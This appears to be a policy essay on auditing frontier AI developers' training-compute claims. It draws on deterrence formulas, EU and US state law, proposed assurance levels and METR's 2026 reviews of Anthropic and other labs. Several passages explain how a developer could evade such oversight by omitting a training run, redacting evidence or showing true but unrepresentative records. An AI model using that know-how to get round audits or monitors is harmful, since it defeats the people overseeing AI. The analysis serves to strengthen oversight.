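At 90% detection with no false accusations, a $1 million fine deters cheating only when the gain is below $900,000. False accusations weaken deterrence because honest parties sometimes pay the fine too, which makes honesty less attractive. The effect is greatest when detection is rare. At 5% detection, the fine has to be more than 20 times the gain, and a 1% chance of a false accusation raises that to 25 times. To discourage baseless challenges, the system requires a challenger to pay a deposit, which the challenger loses if the accusation fails.

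Detection also has to lead to punishment. If the auditor catches 90% of cheaters but can convince a court in only half of those cases, the chance of a fine is 45%. Under the first formula, a $1 million fine then deters only gains below about $820,000, instead of the $9 million it would deter if every detection led to a fine. Evidence that outsiders can check may therefore deter more cheating than a larger sample would.

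The basic formula leaves out damage to reputation, which can matter more than the fine. If exposure would also cost a developer $4 million in lost contracts, the total penalty is $5 million and the limit rises from $9 million to $45 million. A government that wants a military advantage may not measure its gain in money, and a start-up close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay.

It also treats each audit as a single event. If one audit has a 30% chance of exposing a false claim, four independent audits have a 76% chance of exposing it. But if all four rely on the same incomplete list of chips, they are not independent, and the fourth is as likely to miss a hidden cluster as the first.

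## Comparing real audits with the formal models

The deterrence formulas assume that someone checks the figure a developer reports and that a false report leads to a fine. Current law guarantees neither for training compute. Several laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers they cover, but none clearly requires an outsider to recalculate the total or inspect the logs behind it.

### What the law requires

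European Union law comes closest. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that states the training compute and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer calculates this figure itself, within the Commission's 30% margin of error.

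The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let it demand documents, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. It can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer. An official could probably use these powers to check a declared total against the scheduler logs, but the Act does not require anyone to do so.

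California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The Llama 3.1 run is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they don't have to publish their compute calculations. A developer that privately calculated 0.9×10²⁶ operations for a run that actually used 1.2×10²⁶ could treat the model as exempt, and nobody would routinely check the calculation.

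*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The guide concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois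 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits will presumably test whether a company follows its own safety framework, which may contain very few commitments about compute.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Even if auditors caught most false figures, the fines would deter companies from reporting them only when the gains were modest. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million.

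The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on independent evaluations in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluating a finished model doesn't require checking how much compute was used to train it, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation rather than a fine.

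### Four levels of assurance

With so little in law, developers and auditors mostly negotiate how deep an audit goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that people who read an audit report know how far to rely on it. These are the parts of their scheme that bear on compute:

| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | Deception it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training | Any intentional concealment |
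| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Undisclosed runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, plus continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that the designers didn't foresee |

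Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and negligence but are less likely to find fraud. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors account for possible deception and should catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs.

Showing that a company's compute records are complete depends on compute accounting, which means systematically tracking where its computing went. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. An AAL-2 auditor therefore receives compute allocation records but has no strong way to show that they are complete. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced developer that uses every opportunity to cheat.

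In cryptographic terms, the first two levels treat the developer as honest but fallible, AAL-3 treats it roughly as a covert party, and AAL-4 treats it as malicious. The scale has no equivalent levels for the auditor. The main restraints on the auditor are non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches, professional sanctions, and secured laptops or rooms. Brundage and colleagues mention a technical alternative, OpenMined's PySyft framework, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested with protected H100s so that each side could keep its material from the other. The tests used only small systems that were not in production.

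Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

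AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at either level couldn't rule out an undeclared training run.

An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one form of this, in which the auditor establishes that the flagship model is well controlled but does not examine a riskier internal model. A compute audit has the same problem if it verifies every chip-hour of one declared run and readers take the result as a finding about the whole cluster.

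### METR's reviews in 2026

Some of the best-documented cases of outsiders reading a frontier developer's internal records come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR used to be cautious about the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that nobody should think it audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work with those models consisted of informal pilots.

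METR's 2026 reviews are a useful comparison because METR saw some of the records that a compute audit would need and published the terms of its access. None of the reviews was meant to verify a training-compute total.

#### The May 2026 review

In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic gave METR: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up with participants. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a published report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

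METR found several problems with the survey. On the key question, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result was compatible with a substantial risk. Five people first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR received only summaries of these follow-up conversations.

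METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field after months of use.

METR and Anthropic had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication, but it used neither right. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

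#### The four-company pilot

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could use in a joint public report, but they had no right to approve the report.

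A company could leave silently at any point before approving any of its information for publication. It could also redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR mentioned this only where it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

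Letting a company withdraw silently resembles a weakness in the coin flip for choosing samples. If a party can see how the audit is going and then withdraw without penalty, the published audits will tend to be the favourable ones. All four companies named in the report stayed, but the rules would have let another company start and withdraw without readers knowing.

#### The November 2026 assessment

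METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for much of the increase.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the case closest to a compute audit. According to uncutnews' German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic provided data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute in different areas, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed the staff responsible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.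 That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the compute data Anthropic provided.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

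Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown other companies how to speed up too. This second argument would apply to many records in a compute audit, because a log that shows which training methods used the least compute would also help its readers use those methods.

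#### Employee-level access

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. UA.News adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

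Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from evaluators. Without the architecture, an evaluator can't properly estimate training compute from parameters and tokens, and would have to work from chips and running time. Withholding the architecture may protect less than Anthropic intends, since an evaluator could work out the number of active parameters from a run's total compute and token count.

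METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's arrangement has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, each study a narrow question and need permission to publish.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with a composite of the formal designs. An independent anchor is evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own records.

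| Case | Evidence source | Independent anchor | Sampling rule | Secrecy measure | Dispute route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 review | Anthropic's documents and answers | METR's own tests; months of public use | None reported | Non-disclosure agreement, small team | Exchange of drafts; Anthropic could veto publication |
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and company information | METR's tests of the models it received | None reported | Companies approve each disclosure | Companies comment on a draft, or leave silently before approving any disclosure |
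| November 2026 assessment | Internal data and interviews | Public models, which outsiders can test | None reported | Redaction of any non-public information | METR discloses that redactions matter |
| Employee-level access | Internal systems and staff | None required by the reported terms | Evaluators explore within set limits | Excluded topics, company hardware | METR can publicly contest redactions |
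| Formal design | Records committed in advance | Chips, network taps or power meters | Random draw after the commitment | Isolated room or zero-knowledge proof | A referee repeats the disputed step |

Access grew during 2026 and METR gained more freedom to publish, but neither change made it harder for a developer to omit information.

### What practice takes for granted

All four arrangements rely on a cooperative developer. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR said its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the process.

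Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position omits one large training run from the compute data it gives an evaluator. The evaluator has no separate chip inventory, and no commitment made before the review, to check the data against. If the missing run hides a recent jump in compute, the evaluator will wrongly attribute the progress to AI assistance instead of extra chips. The soundness guarantee in the formal designs is meant to prevent this kind of error.

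Testing a model directly gives an evaluator better evidence because the developer can't simply write down the result it wants. In the four-company pilot, METR could measure the capabilities of the models it received, but it relied on each company's statement that the company had no stronger model.

The arrangements also rely on an auditor that keeps its promises. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. Anthropic took a similar precaution in the November assessment. According to The Indian Express, METR understood that the model codenames it received differed from those Anthropic used internally.

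These measures suit an honest-but-curious auditor whose staff might accidentally disclose something. They would do little to stop a malicious auditor, which could ignore its own rules about silos. An honest auditor's files can also be at risk from outsiders. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

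Company laptops give the developer more control over its files than a promise does, because the developer can limit what the auditor opens and copies. But they might also let the developer see which records the auditor reads. Brundage and colleagues want evaluation environments to prevent the developer from observing tests, so that it can't prepare for them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to put protecting secrets ahead of protecting the audit.

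If the developer committed to its records before the review, it could watch every request without being able to change the answers, which would ease this conflict. Adding this to employee-level access would take little extra work, provided the developer could say in advance which records the commitment covered.

### What judgement and interviews add

The formal models arguably leave out what makes real audits useful. METR's most telling finding in May concerned a survey participant who hadn't answered the question. Anthropic could have committed to all 16 responses and proved flawlessly that it had counted them by its own rule, but someone would still have had to notice that the rule treated a missing answer as a "no" and that the lowest option on the form was far too broad.

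Compute audits involve similar decisions. A proof that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP does not show whether a batch of synthetic data belonged in the total. A person who reads the planning documents might find that the developer moved the batch to another project a week before filing its notification.

METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to Infobae. An auditor allowed only one round of questions would have stopped at its first conclusion. But a flexible investigation also lets a developer steer the auditor by choosing what to provide next.

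Interviews can reach facts that appear in no log. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for employees who want to report misconduct, and at AAL-4 they would offer rewards to people who reveal unaccounted computing. The formula for sampling records gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden run, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

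1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If only 20 people know about a hidden run, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls to 18%. A developer that wanted to hide a run would tell as few people as possible and choose them for their loyalty, so their decisions wouldn't be independent and the real chance could be much lower. Even so, whistleblowers can reveal a cluster that is missing from every inventory, which neither replay nor a proof of training can do.

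Auditors also have to interpret what staff tell them. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An auditor could use a hash to confirm that nobody had altered the poll, but not that its result was meaningful.

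Interviews work best when staff can speak freely, and METR proposed in October that developers allow private ones. Private interviews would also give a malicious auditor its best opportunity to learn secrets. The two sides can't agree on every question in advance, an employee may reveal a secret without realising it, and there is no simulator for a conversation that could prove it leaks nothing extra. Developers that fear their auditor will therefore want to restrict interviews, even though they are the evidence most likely to expose a hidden training run.

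### Selective disclosure

Current practice can be criticised for having no good defence against a developer that shows auditors true but unrepresentative records. METR's reviews contain two mild examples of how much the choice of evidence can matter, though neither shows any intention to deceive.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, which Infobae says was higher because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that somebody looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The public data were correct but supported a different conclusion.

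The other example is Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Someone who had only the public version couldn't have discovered this.

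Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards against omissions, including comparing public documents with private ones, sampling logs at random, and compute accounting. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This reverses the incentive in the four-company pilot, where a company faced no penalty for leaving early.

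The formal tools could help with redactions too. If Anthropic had published a Merkle root of everything it showed METR for the November assessment, it would have revealed nothing about the contents to the public, but a regulator that later obtained the documents could have confirmed that they were the ones METR had read. The check would take a computer well under a minute for a few hundred documents. The root wouldn't show that Anthropic had given METR everything relevant. Showing that would require a commitment to a complete index of records and a random draw from it.

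### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The formal models assume that an auditor wants to find false claims. A real auditor's motivation depends on who selects it and what it stands to lose. According to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

To avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL. It relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. METR says it discloses any conflict of interest that it can't remove. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's programme requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it.

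But developers do give METR access to their models and free tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also can't do its work without their cooperation. A developer that disliked a report could be slower to invite METR back, and METR's own account of the four-company pilot shows that this concern affected which redactions it fought. An auditor in this position has to protect its reputation with both developers and the public. It may lose its access if it is too harsh and loses the public's trust if it is too lenient, but the public takes much longer to notice.

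Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, propose standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-2, they want auditors to earn their income from a range of clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors, and several auditors would work on the same company for years. The AAL-3 audit is then reliable as long as the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent, much as refereed delegation needs one honest party.

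They would also create a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. In a case like the November assessment, its staff could read what Anthropic had removed and judge whether METR's conclusions followed, without anyone publishing the details. But the staff would then know the developer's secrets too, which would add to the developer's risk.
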